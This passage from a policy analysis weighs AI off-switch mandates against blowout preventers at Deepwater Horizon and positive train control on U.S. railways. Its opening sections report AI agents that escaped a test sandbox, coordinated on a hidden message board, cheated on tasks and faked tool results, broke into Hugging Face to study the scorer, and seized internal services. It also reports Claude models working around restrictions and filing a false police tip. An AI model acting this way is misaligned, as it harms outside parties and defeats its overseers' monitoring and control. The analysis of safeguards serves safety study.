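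The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. When it disclosed the incident on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers.

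OpenAI then let three outside investigators examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Two of the investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had set up a message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

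Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they assumed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

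The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied passwords, private code and some data. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### From the first signs to the shutdown

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
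| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; at about this time an internal team notices some of the behaviour |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
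| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity |
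| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks the test |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the research model's family |

Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to pick out real threats among routine security alerts. OpenAI was still unaware of its role on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

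OpenAI didn't explain in its August reports why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or what the team that noticed the behaviour in May did about it. It reported when responders began stopping the runs on 19 July, but not when the last one ended. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the runs ended together early on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, but they don't know why. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also hadn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

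### The off-switch

OpenAI could stop its agents and did so on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

To stop an AI system, someone has to notice a problem, decide to act, and carry out the shutdown. An off-switch speeds up only the last step. About 205 hours passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets and OpenAI's first move to stop the runs, and the alert that prompted this move came 199 hours in. A perfect off-switch, pressed immediately after the alert, would have saved less than 3% of that time. Because a shutdown depends on detection, engineers in chemical plants treat the sensor that detects a problem as part of the shutdown system.

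The switch OpenAI had was also incomplete. OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down everything known to be running on the research model's family, and it found another version six days later. It is now building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by the type of agent or task. Better tools would have shortened the clean-up, but they wouldn't have alerted anyone on 11 July that there was something to stop.

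### Monitoring and interpretability

OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring partly worked. It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but staff didn't grasp what the first two meant. People had noticed the message board by late May, yet the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand its significance.

OpenAI also ran these tests without the systems it had built to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It was already using those systems on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

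That is the best evidence that a different safeguard would have changed the outcome, but it comes from OpenAI's own retrospective test. The company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, which makes the test easier to pass. Wijk and colleagues could not check the result because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on-call staff had declined to do so on 27 June.

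Reading what a model writes about its plans is much easier than interpretability. OpenAI's reports don't describe any interpretability tool monitoring these agents. Such a tool might have added little, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer. But about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained tool results that agents had faked. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests. More skilful fakes would make transcripts less reliable and strengthen the case for interpretability.

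### Capability limits

OpenAI blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests from customers. It deliberately removed that block for ExploitGym, since a test of a dangerous ability measures very little if the ability is blocked. Withholding the research model from the public didn't help either, because the harm happened inside the company's own testing programme.

OpenAI could have set other limits and still run the test. It let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the message board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. Removing those tasks, or capping how much the agents could reason, would probably have made the attack less likely, though the measurement would have been less complete.

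In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack computers outside their task more than 100-fold. This setup steers a model's behaviour without reducing its abilities, so it isn't strictly a capability limit. But the result suggests that OpenAI could have made the agents safer without retraining them.

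### Environment hardening

The test environment had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had tested and validated it, but the agents still reached the internet. After the July outage, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Of the four safeguards, better hardening would have done the most to prevent the attack itself, because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face if their environment had contained them. OpenAI has since reduced its research systems' internet access and put risky work behind two independent layers of network controls. A single failure should no longer be enough to let an agent out, but a future model might still find a way through both layers.

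### Would a shutdown drill have helped?

A supporter of off-switch rules could reply that a mandate can require practice in using the switch as well as the switch itself. The events of 19 July support this reply. After the alert at 12:03, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at about 14:43. By 16:00 they had taken control of a machine in OpenAI's research systems, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

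OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule had been in force and the alert had counted as severe, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. A team that had rehearsed a shutdown would have been more likely to meet that deadline.

A drill might also have changed the decision on 27 June if staff had rehearsed deciding whether to stop a test as well as how to stop it. People who know they can stop a test quickly and with little disruption have less reason to let a suspicious one continue. But in the July outage, OpenAI did interrupt its tests, then restarted them two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing. A useful drill would therefore have to cover who may approve a restart and what they need to know first. The case for drills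 is strong for the damage to OpenAI's own systems and weaker for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's unintended actions

Anthropic took longer to detect its own problem, but the consequences were much less serious. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by U.S. government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

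In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable.

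An off-switch could not have helped here either, because submitting a form takes only a moment and the task was over long before anyone knew about the tip. Keeping the model away from live websites would have helped, and Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a blunt form of environment hardening, and no law required it.

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic had already built a system that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a system removes most of the delay between detecting an escape attempt and stopping it. It may still miss a case like the Philadelphia tip, in which the model did not need to escape because its task gave it web access.

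### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which names a safety device. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

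OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations.

This kind of liability gives a company a reason to do any safety work that reduces harm, including work that an auditor can't easily inspect. It can also discourage a company from looking for safety problems. The complaint draws on OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. Penalizing that gap encourages companies to disclose more of the incidents they find, but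 they can also close the gap by finding fewer.

### What the incident can establish about crowding out

OpenAI ran these tests without its reasoning monitors at a time when no law required it to spend money on an off-switch, so an off-switch mandate can't explain the omission. The incident is good evidence that developers neglect some of the harder safety work even without a mandate. It doesn't show whether a mandate would have made the neglect worse, and OpenAI's reports don't include the staffing and spending figures that researchers would need to find out.

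In this incident, work on the shutdown switch and harder safety work seemed to help each other, although both may need the same engineers. To shut down the research model completely, OpenAI had to find every version of it, which is also useful for hardening. Its new monitors alert people who can end a run, so better monitoring makes the switch more useful.

OpenAI's response to the incident will make the effects of any future law harder to study. The company paused some training, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. If Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act soon, this increase in voluntary work could hide a crowding-out effect. If the work then declines as the incident fades from memory, the law could appear to have crowded it out even if it played no part. The Act might not cover a repeat of the incident, because it excludes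 events during structured testing.

The break-in also became famous because several safeguards failed together, so the 80 or more incidents in California's complaint would be a better sample. Comparing which safeguards were running in each incident and how far the agents got would help researchers estimate each safeguard's value.

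## Blowout preventers and the Deepwater Horizon disaster

The blowout preventer, which U.S. rules required on offshore oil wells long before 2010, is the closest physical counterpart to an AI off-switch. It is a stack of heavy valves on top of the well, on the seabed in deep water, and the drill pipe runs through the middle. Crews normally use dense drilling mud and cement to hold back the high-pressure oil and gas in the rock, and they close the preventer if oil or gas gets into the well anyway.

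The crew can choose among several valves. An annular preventer squeezes a rubber ring around whatever is in the hole, and pipe rams close two blocks around the drill pipe. The last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the pipe and then seal the hole. The crew can trigger the blades with a button, and many rigs also have a "deadman" that automatically triggers them if the preventer loses power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig.

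On 20 April 2010, the preventer on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico failed to seal it. Explosions on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the well, killed 11 people and injured 17, and oil flowed into the Gulf for nearly three months. BP ran the well, Transocean owned the rig, Halliburton supplied the cement and Cameron built the preventer.

### What the rules required before 2010

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the regulator, required annular preventers, rams and blind shear rams, with two separate control units, called pods, to operate them. This named-feature mandate came with regular tests. In a pressure test, the crew closed a valve and pumped fluid against it to look for leaks. Once a week, the crew also opened and closed the valves to check that they moved. Neither test cut pipe, because cutting pipe can damage the blades. In 1992 the industry asked the MMS to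 allow 14 days between pressure tests instead of seven, arguing that frequent tests slowed drilling and could wear out the equipment.

The weekly test could use a low-pressure control that closes the blades on an empty hole. In an emergency, a separate high-pressure control had to drive them through the pipe. U.S. rules didn't require testing the high-pressure control in 2010, and still didn't four years later, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). The rules also didn't require a deadman on rigs like the Deepwater Horizon.

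By 2003, the MMS required companies to supply information showing that the blades could cut the pipe in use at the highest pressure expected at the surface, according to WEST Engineering Services' *Shear Ram Capabilities Study* (2004). But a company could supply this information without cutting any pipe, and the documents could be out of date.

When the Deepwater Horizon entered service in 2001, the rig's manual listed its blowout preventer's blades as able to cut pipe 6⅝ inches across, based on the ratings at the time from the manufacturer, Cameron. In 2007 Cameron published a new calculation method, which showed that the blades couldn't reliably cut pipe that size. The crew still used it for most of the drilling at Macondo. The Chemical Safety Board found no documented risk assessment by BP or Transocean that dealt with the problem. An official who had only the 2001 documents would not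 have seen the problem.

### Whether the blades could cut the pipe

The MMS had paid for research that gave it good reason to doubt the blades. WEST Engineering Services' *Mini Shear Study* (2002) covered 14 rigs from a recent round of upgrades. The companies responsible for seven of them had chosen not to test whether the blades could cut their drill pipe. In workshop tests for the other seven, the blades cut the pipe and sealed on five, or 71%.

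Workshop tests don't reproduce the pressure of deep water on the equipment. When the engineers adjusted the results for each rig's maximum water depth, only three of six rigs passed. The seventh was left out because its data were incomplete. The sample was small and not random, and even in a random sample, three passes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The 2004 study restated the result as three rigs out of fourteen, which wrongly counts the untested rigs as failures. The tests were still useful because they led to modified equipment on two of the rigs.

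The 2004 study examined 214 cutting tests from three manufacturers. It has no overall pass rate for rigs, and asks instead how well engineers could predict the force they needed. The usual formula was

*F* = 0.577 × *S* × *A*

where *S* is the strength of the steel and *A* is the area of metal in a cross-section of the pipe. Take a pipe 6⅝ inches across with walls about half an inch thick. It has about 10 square inches of metal, and a common grade of steel has a minimum strength of 135,000 pounds per square inch. The formula gives about 780,000 pounds of force. One Cameron model in the study could exert 717,000 pounds at a typical operating pressure, so it would probably fail.

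In 49 of the 214 tests, or 23%, cutting the pipe took more force than the formula predicted. That percentage is the formula's error rate, and many of those preventers still had force to spare. But a company could do the calculation honestly and still overestimate what its blades could cut. WEST Engineering Services recommended adding a safety margin and testing the actual pipe wherever the margin was thin.

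The Anchorage Daily News (2010) reported a month after the explosion that the regulator and the industry had known for years that the last resort for stopping a blowout might not work. Even Norwegian guidance set no reliability target for cutting pipe, though its target for sealing around a pipe or closing an open hole is fewer than one failure in 100.

### The evening of 20 April

The crew was preparing to leave the well so that another facility could later produce oil from it. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out of the well, but it failed. The National Commission, which President Obama set up to investigate the disaster, couldn't establish exactly how. Its chief counsel reported that some Halliburton staff knew of potential problems with the cement and didn't tell BP. BP's procedures didn't require it to identify and evaluate all the risks of the cement job.

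The crew then ran a negative pressure test, which could have revealed the failure. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for signs that anything is pushing in from the rock. BP and Transocean staff misread the results and concluded that the cement had held. They continued replacing the heavy mud in the upper part of the well with seawater, which removed the weight holding back the oil and gas.

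The times below come from the Chemical Safety Board, which used a computer simulation to estimate when the flow began.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8:00 p.m. | After declaring the pressure test a success, the crew resumes pumping seawater |
| 8:51 p.m. | Oil and gas begin to enter the well |
| 9:09 p.m. | The crew sends the returning fluid overboard; the flow is already strong enough to detect |
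| 9:31 p.m. | The driller notices an odd pressure reading |
| 9:43 p.m. | The crew closes an annular preventer, which leaks |
| 9:47 p.m. | The crew closes pipe rams, which seal the well |
| 9:49 p.m. | Gas already above the preventer explodes on the rig |
| 9:52–9:56 p.m. | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button, with no apparent effect |

As in the OpenAI break-in, most of the delay came before anyone used the switch. Oil and gas had been entering the well for about 52 minutes when the crew closed the first valve, and the rig exploded six minutes later. By then even a perfect seal couldn't have stopped the gas already rising toward the rig, though it could have prevented most of the oil spill.

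The explosion probably cut the lines to the preventer and set off the deadman. The blades moved, but the drill pipe had bent partly out of their reach, so they punctured it without cutting all the way through. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the puncture restarted the flow that the pipe rams had stopped a few minutes earlier.

### Where the investigators disagree

Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company, studied the recovered preventer for the U.S. government. Its report, *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), gave the same main cause: the blades couldn't close because part of the pipe was trapped between the ram blocks. The finding did not change the National Commission's conclusions, according to Claims Journal (2011).

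Investigators disagree about when the pipe bent. Det Norske Veritas believed that it buckled as soon as the well began flowing, long before the explosion, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *DNV* (2011). The Chemical Safety Board thinks it buckled later, when the pipe rams closed and created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe. If the Board is right, a crew could close its pipe rams correctly and unknowingly disable the blades above them.

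Investigators also differ on when the blades closed. Earlier reports left open whether the deadman closed them on 20 April or a remotely operated vehicle triggered them on 22 April, while oil was pouring out. The Chemical Safety Board had evidence that most of the earlier investigators lacked, from a second round of tests ordered by a court. These tests showed that switches on the original test equipment worked the opposite way from what the examiners had assumed. The Board considers its own account the most likely but doesn't rule out all the others.

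Both accounts show that the rules didn't require the blades to cut a pipe that had moved off centre. Cameron had designed them to cut a pipe in the centre of the hole.

### Faults that the tests missed

The preventer had other faults that weekly testing had not exposed. Either of its two pods should have been able to trigger the blades. In the blue pod, bad wiring had drained the main battery, leaving the pod useless. In the yellow pod, a crucial valve was wired incorrectly, so its two magnetic coils worked against each other and would have held it shut. But a second battery had probably run down, which left one coil without power and allowed the other to open the valve. The blades probably moved that night only because that battery had run down.

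Testing the whole deadman system might not have revealed any of these faults. Its two pods each contained two computers, and any one of the four could complete the sequence, so a crew would see the same result whether one worked or all four did. Cameron's factory procedure tested each computer separately, and the Chemical Safety Board concluded that neither wiring fault could have passed it. An AI off-switch with several backup routes could have the same problem, because an auditor who watches the model stop may not learn which routes worked.

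Emails show that at least one senior supervisor on the rig knew that the sealing blades weren't rated for the 6⅝-inch pipe. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe first with a stronger set of blades, which can't seal the well. The deadman, the automatic backup, couldn't carry out both steps, so for most of the drilling it might well have failed even with straight pipe and perfect wiring. By 20 April the crew had changed to 5½-inch pipe, which the sealing blades could cut if it was centred and the pressure wasn't too high.

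This is strong evidence of hollow compliance. The rig had the device the law required, and its crew ran the routine tests, but for long periods nobody could have relied on the device in an emergency.

### Whether the mandate caused the neglect

It is much harder to show that the mandate caused the companies to neglect cementing and well design. They also neglected the preventer, which should have been in excellent condition if the mandate had simply crowded out other work.

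The rules may have crowded out safety work in a narrower way. Crews did the weekly tests that the rules required and left the emergency controls, which the rules didn't cover, largely untested. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this pattern when two tasks compete for the same crew's time. But a company reluctant to spend money on tests would have behaved the same way without a mandate, and there are no figures on what BP or Transocean would have spent without one. The companies would probably have supplied much of the required equipment anyway, which limits how much other work the mandate could have displaced. By 2010, for example, the regulator believed that every rig of the Deepwater Horizon's type already had a deadman, although no rule required one.

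The evidence for false assurance is better. BP's and Transocean's internal standards both required two barriers between the oil and the surface, and both companies counted an open preventer as one of them, assuming that someone or something would close it in time. Offshore Engineer's *Macondo* recalls that before the disaster the industry regarded the subsea preventer as the "ultimate bulwark" against losing control of a well, a belief that gives a company less reason to worry about the quality of its cement.

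The mistaken belief that mattered most on the evening of the blowout was that the cement had sealed the well. The crew kept removing mud because it thought the pressure test had confirmed the seal. The Chemical Safety Board's account of the evening does not depend on anyone having accepted poor cement because they expected the blowout preventer to save them.

Cost pressure explains the shortcuts in the well itself more directly than crowding out does. The National Commission concluded that many of the decisions that increased the risk also saved the companies time and money, whether or not that was the purpose. This finding is consistent with cost pressure but doesn't prove it was the motive. Cost pressure also explains why the companies neglected both the preventer and the cement, which the crowding-out theory does not.

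Weak regulation is the best documented of the three. In 2010, U.S. rules didn't specify how many physical barriers a well needed, and they required a formal hazard analysis for production facilities but not for drilling rigs. The MMS had known since 2002 that the blades might not cut, and since 2003 that crews couldn't verify that a deadman would work. BP and Transocean also operated in countries whose rules required them to identify their most important safety equipment and prove that it worked. They didn't do this adequately in the Gulf of Mexico, where no rule required it. This suggests that the missing rules mattered more than the existing one, though weak regulation better explains why nobody stopped the neglect than why it began.

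Broader rules don't guarantee safety either. Australia also relied on companies to assess their own major hazards, and its Montara well had a serious blowout eight months before Macondo.

### What replaced the old rules

In October 2010 the government issued emergency drilling rules, which it made permanent with some changes in 2012. The rules required rigs like the Deepwater Horizon to have a deadman and to test it on deck and again after installing the preventer on the well. An outside party had to verify that the blades could cut the pipe under the expected conditions. Companies also needed at least two independent barriers when completing or abandoning a well, a requirement that addressed the cement directly.

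A separate management-based rule, on Safety and Environmental Management Systems, covers hazard analysis and equipment maintenance. The Chemical Safety Board objected that the rule set no target for reducing risk, so a company could comply even if its analysis was weak. The Board also thought the new attention to preventers would probably improve them, but it wanted the same outside checks for other essential equipment, such as gas detectors and pressure relief valves.

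The regulator considered requiring a second blind shear ram but decided in 2012 to wait. BP promised to fit two on rigs like the Deepwater Horizon as part of its guilty plea that year. The extra blades can help if a thick joint in the pipe blocks the first set. But on a preventer with fewer than five slots for rams, they may have to take the place of a pipe ram, the type of ram that briefly sealed the Macondo well. A British review panel declined to recommend a fixed number of blades and said that companies should give priority to keeping the well under control in the first place.

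The Interior Department's 2016 well control rule required a second set of shear rams on subsea preventers, but only one set had to be able to seal the well. The department relaxed parts of the rule in 2019 and tightened some again in 2023. In August 2026 it proposed easing separate rules for the Arctic, the Trump administration's second attempt to do so (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

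There is little direct evidence of how much these changes have improved safety. Disasters on the scale of Macondo are so rare that many years without one prove little. When the Chemical Safety Board reported in 2014, companies had to submit performance data such as injuries, illnesses and spills, which are almost no help in judging whether a particular preventer would work.

Tests of the blades could provide better evidence, but *Evaluate Oil and Gas Industry’s Ability to Perform BOP Shearing Tests* (2023), a study for BSEE, which now regulates offshore safety, noted that all the research on shear rams since Macondo had been done without flowing fluid. In a real blowout, the blades have to close while oil and gas rush past them at high pressure.

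## Automatic train braking and railway safety budgets

U.S. railways are a better test than offshore drilling of whether a mandate takes money away from other safety work. In 2008 Congress ordered railways to install a braking system that cost billions of dollars, and some of them had very little money to spare.

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically when the driver fails to. A dispatch office tells the locomotive's computer the speed limits and which stretch of track the train may enter. Devices beside the track report the state of the signals and switches. The computer keeps recalculating the distance the train needs to slow down or stop. It warns the driver as the train nears the point where it must start braking, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

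Positive train control (PTC) is designed to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

### The 2008 mandate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, first recommended such a system after a head-on collision in 1969. Congress did not require one until 2008. On 12 September that year, a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth neighbourhood of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, which became law 34 days later, gave railways until the end of 2015 to install PTC on main lines that carry passengers or chemicals poisonous to inhale.

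In its effect on budgets, the law was a named-feature mandate, because a railway couldn't spend the money for automatic braking on driver training or track repairs instead, even if those would have saved more lives. It resembled a performance standard in that railways could choose their own equipment, provided that it performed the four functions and worked on other railways' tracks.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, estimated that its 2010 rule on positive train control (PTC) would cost about $13.2 billion and produce about $674 million in safety benefits, or nearly $20 of cost for every dollar of benefit. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the estimate in *Positive Train Control* (2013). GAO had little confidence in the exact figures, and found that some of the data were up to ten years old, but agreed that the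 costs exceeded the safety benefits. The FRA left out possible commercial gains, such as fuel savings, because it couldn't tell whether or when they would arrive. In the Federal Register (2010), the FRA described the law as a public policy decision that safety warranted PTC "despite the implementation costs".

Each dollar spent on PTC bought about five cents' worth of safety. Suppose other safety work only breaks even, returning a dollar of safety for each dollar spent. Railways would then cancel the mandate's whole safety benefit if they took about five cents of every PTC dollar from that work. In the earlier incentive model, *w* is about 20 here, so the law does net harm once *g* passes 0.05. A diversion that small would be hard to find in a railway's accounts.

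### Late and expensive

PTC required more than 20 major components, many of which nobody had developed when the law passed. By 2013 only one of the four largest freight railways still expected to meet the deadline. The telecommunications regulator then asked railways to stop putting up radio poles that had not gone through environmental and tribal review. Railways said this delayed them by at least a year.

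In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. The railways finished in December 2020, with PTC operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators*.

The final cost is less certain. According to GAO, trade associations expected in 2015 that the largest freight railways would spend more than $9 billion and commuter railways more than $3.5 billion, a total of more than $12.5 billion excluding smaller freight railways. These forecasts came from the industry that had to pay, five years before the work ended.

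### How many lives PTC saves

The NTSB counted 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that positive train control (PTC) would have prevented. These accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to DiVito (2021), in *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation*. That is an average of about six deaths a year, though the deaths came in clusters.

The NTSB counted 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018 that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented. In one of them, in Philadelphia in May 2015, an Amtrak train took a curve at about twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Three months later, Lowy (2015) noted in *Most railroads won't meet safety deadline* that PTC can prevent derailments of this kind. Delays in installing it therefore did harm too.

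Collisions had become much rarer before PTC was in general use. The FRA recorded 79 main-line collisions in 2005, 19 in 2015 and, by a preliminary count, four in 2020. Most of that fall came before 2015, when few railways had a working system. Ron Batory, then head of the FRA, credited better training and certification of drivers, more disciplined operations and other changes in working practice. Attributing the whole fall between 2005 and 2020 to PTC would greatly overstate its effect.

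Installing PTC also created a temporary danger. In February 2018 an Amtrak train in Cayce, South Carolina, ran through a misaligned switch and hit a freight train, killing two crew members. PTC would have prevented the collision, but the railway had turned off the signals there so that workers could install it.

Research since PTC was completed has focused more on its reliability than on its effect on deaths. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, used operating data collected from four railways between 2018 and 2021. They concluded that PTC provides safety benefits but can seriously disrupt service when it stops or slows trains unnecessarily. They set out to measure this disruption and did not estimate how many accidents PTC had prevented. As with blowouts, a few years without a serious accident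 would be weak evidence that the system had worked.

Positive train control (PTC) can't prevent most deaths on U.S. railways. By the FRA's count, 95% happen in collisions at road crossings or involve trespassers. Crossings can be made safer. In North Carolina, median barriers and full-width gates cut driver violations by as much as 98%. But this doesn't show that PTC took money from crossings. Separate federal grants pay for many of those improvements, and deaths at crossings have fallen by about a third since 2000.

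### Who could afford it

The burden of PTC varied widely between railways. Rush and Moscoso (2026) report in *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* that freight railways have invested more than $780 billion in their networks since 1980, or roughly $17 billion a year. At that average rate, PTC cost the largest freight railways about six months' investment. The table compares this with GAO's findings for smaller railways and with figures that *Trains* reported for Metra, Chicago's commuter railway.

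| Railway | Expected cost of PTC | Equivalent to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest freight railways together | Over $9 billion | About six months of the industry's average investment |
| Metra, Chicago | Over $400 million | Two and a half years of its main federal funding |
| San Diego's transit agency | $60–90 million | Six to nine years of its capital budget, which also covers buses |
| One small freight railway | $32 million | Ten years of capital projects |

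These comparisons show where displacement was likely, but not whether any railway cut other safety work, because a railway could instead borrow, raise fares, find a grant or install PTC late.

### What the regulator put off

The clearest recorded case of displacement is at the FRA. The 2008 Act also required the agency to set standards by October 2009 for safety technology on track that has neither signals nor PTC. In GAO's *Rail Safety* (2010), FRA staff said they missed the deadline because they gave priority to the PTC rule. The agency had only just proposed a task force, which couldn't meet until some of its members finished other work on PTC.

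The delay concerned a real danger. In 2005 a switch in the wrong position sent a freight train into a parked train in Graniteville, South Carolina. The crash released a toxic gas, and nine people died. Two of the experts GAO consulted thought that a device showing drivers the switch's position would have prevented the accident, and several thought such devices would be especially useful on track without signals.

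This is good evidence that the mandate took up the time of a small group of specialists. It shows only that the other rule was delayed, and GAO did not estimate whether the delay led to accidents. The evidence still matters for AI because CISA would have to write the off-switch rule quickly and would need some of the same experts for any wider AI security rules.

### Large freight railways

In 2010 the largest freight railways and their trade association warned that paying for PTC could divert money from capacity projects and leave the railways less able to invest in other safety technology. These were forecasts by companies with an interest in a cheaper rule or a later deadline. When GAO interviewed four of these railways in 2015, none named funding as an obstacle to installing PTC.

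The claim that the positive train control (PTC) mandate displaced maintenance on large freight railways is unsupported, and their accident record gives little sign of neglect. The rate of accidents caused by track faults has fallen by 49% since 2005, according to Rush and Moscoso, who both work for the freight railways' trade association. The rate might have fallen further without PTC, but if railways had paid for PTC by letting their track decay, derailments should have increased.

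There is a better case that the PTC mandate slowed the adoption of other safety technology. FRA officials and some experts told GAO in 2010 that railways weren't looking to spend capital on such technology because of their existing spending on PTC. This is stronger evidence than a forecast because it describes what railways were doing at the time, but it comes from interviews, without budget figures to support it.

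GAO also heard about several obstacles that would have existed without the PTC mandate. FRA staff said that railways generally wanted a new technology to pay for itself within one or two years. Electronically controlled brakes, which stop a long train sooner, would mainly benefit the railway, but a shipping company that owned the cars would often have to pay for them. The FRA's own track rules also discouraged better inspection, because a railway had to act on every defect it found, including tiny ones that posed almost no risk. A more sensitive instrument could therefore bring more repairs and liability.

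The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 looks at first like the kind of accident that displacement would cause. A wheel bearing overheated and failed, derailing a Norfolk Southern freight train that carried vinyl chloride and other hazardous chemicals. PTC doesn't monitor bearings, but trackside detectors can, and GAO's experts had listed such detectors among the most promising safety technologies in 2010.

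But those experts also considered the detectors more widely deployed than the other technologies on their list, and Norfolk Southern had them on this line. The detectors registered the bearing's rising temperature, but the alarm came too late for the crew to stop safely. More closely spaced detectors or a lower alarm threshold might have helped. Blaming the PTC mandate would require evidence that Norfolk Southern had planned such improvements and dropped them to pay for PTC, and there is none.

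The companies that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover have large revenues, so financially they resemble the large freight railways more than San Diego's transit agency. But they may be short of engineers rather than money. If the same few engineers have to build the off-switch and secure the network, the FRA's experience is the better guide.

### Small freight and commuter railways

Small freight railways had thinner profits and older locomotives, some worth less than the PTC equipment they would need. One stated in its installation plan that paying for PTC would mean diverting money from routine maintenance. This is more specific than a trade association's warning, but it is still only a statement of intent, and GAO did not report whether the railway followed through. Displacement is plausible here, but it would affect only a few of the more than 500 small freight railways, since most didn't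 have to install PTC.

Commuter railways are public agencies that depend on fares and government funding. In 2010 they already needed an estimated $12.6 billion to bring their existing assets into good repair, and GAO warned that PTC could delay this work further. Their trade association told Metro Magazine that by 2015 the railways had spent $950 million on PTC, while Congress had appropriated $50 million for it.

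The closest thing to a recorded cut comes from GAO's interviews that year. One commuter railway said it had "depleted" its capital programme to pay for PTC and could keep operating safely only because the state funded its other needs. PTC therefore displaced the railway's own spending, but the state replaced at least some of it. Without the state's money, the mandate might have made the railway more dangerous.

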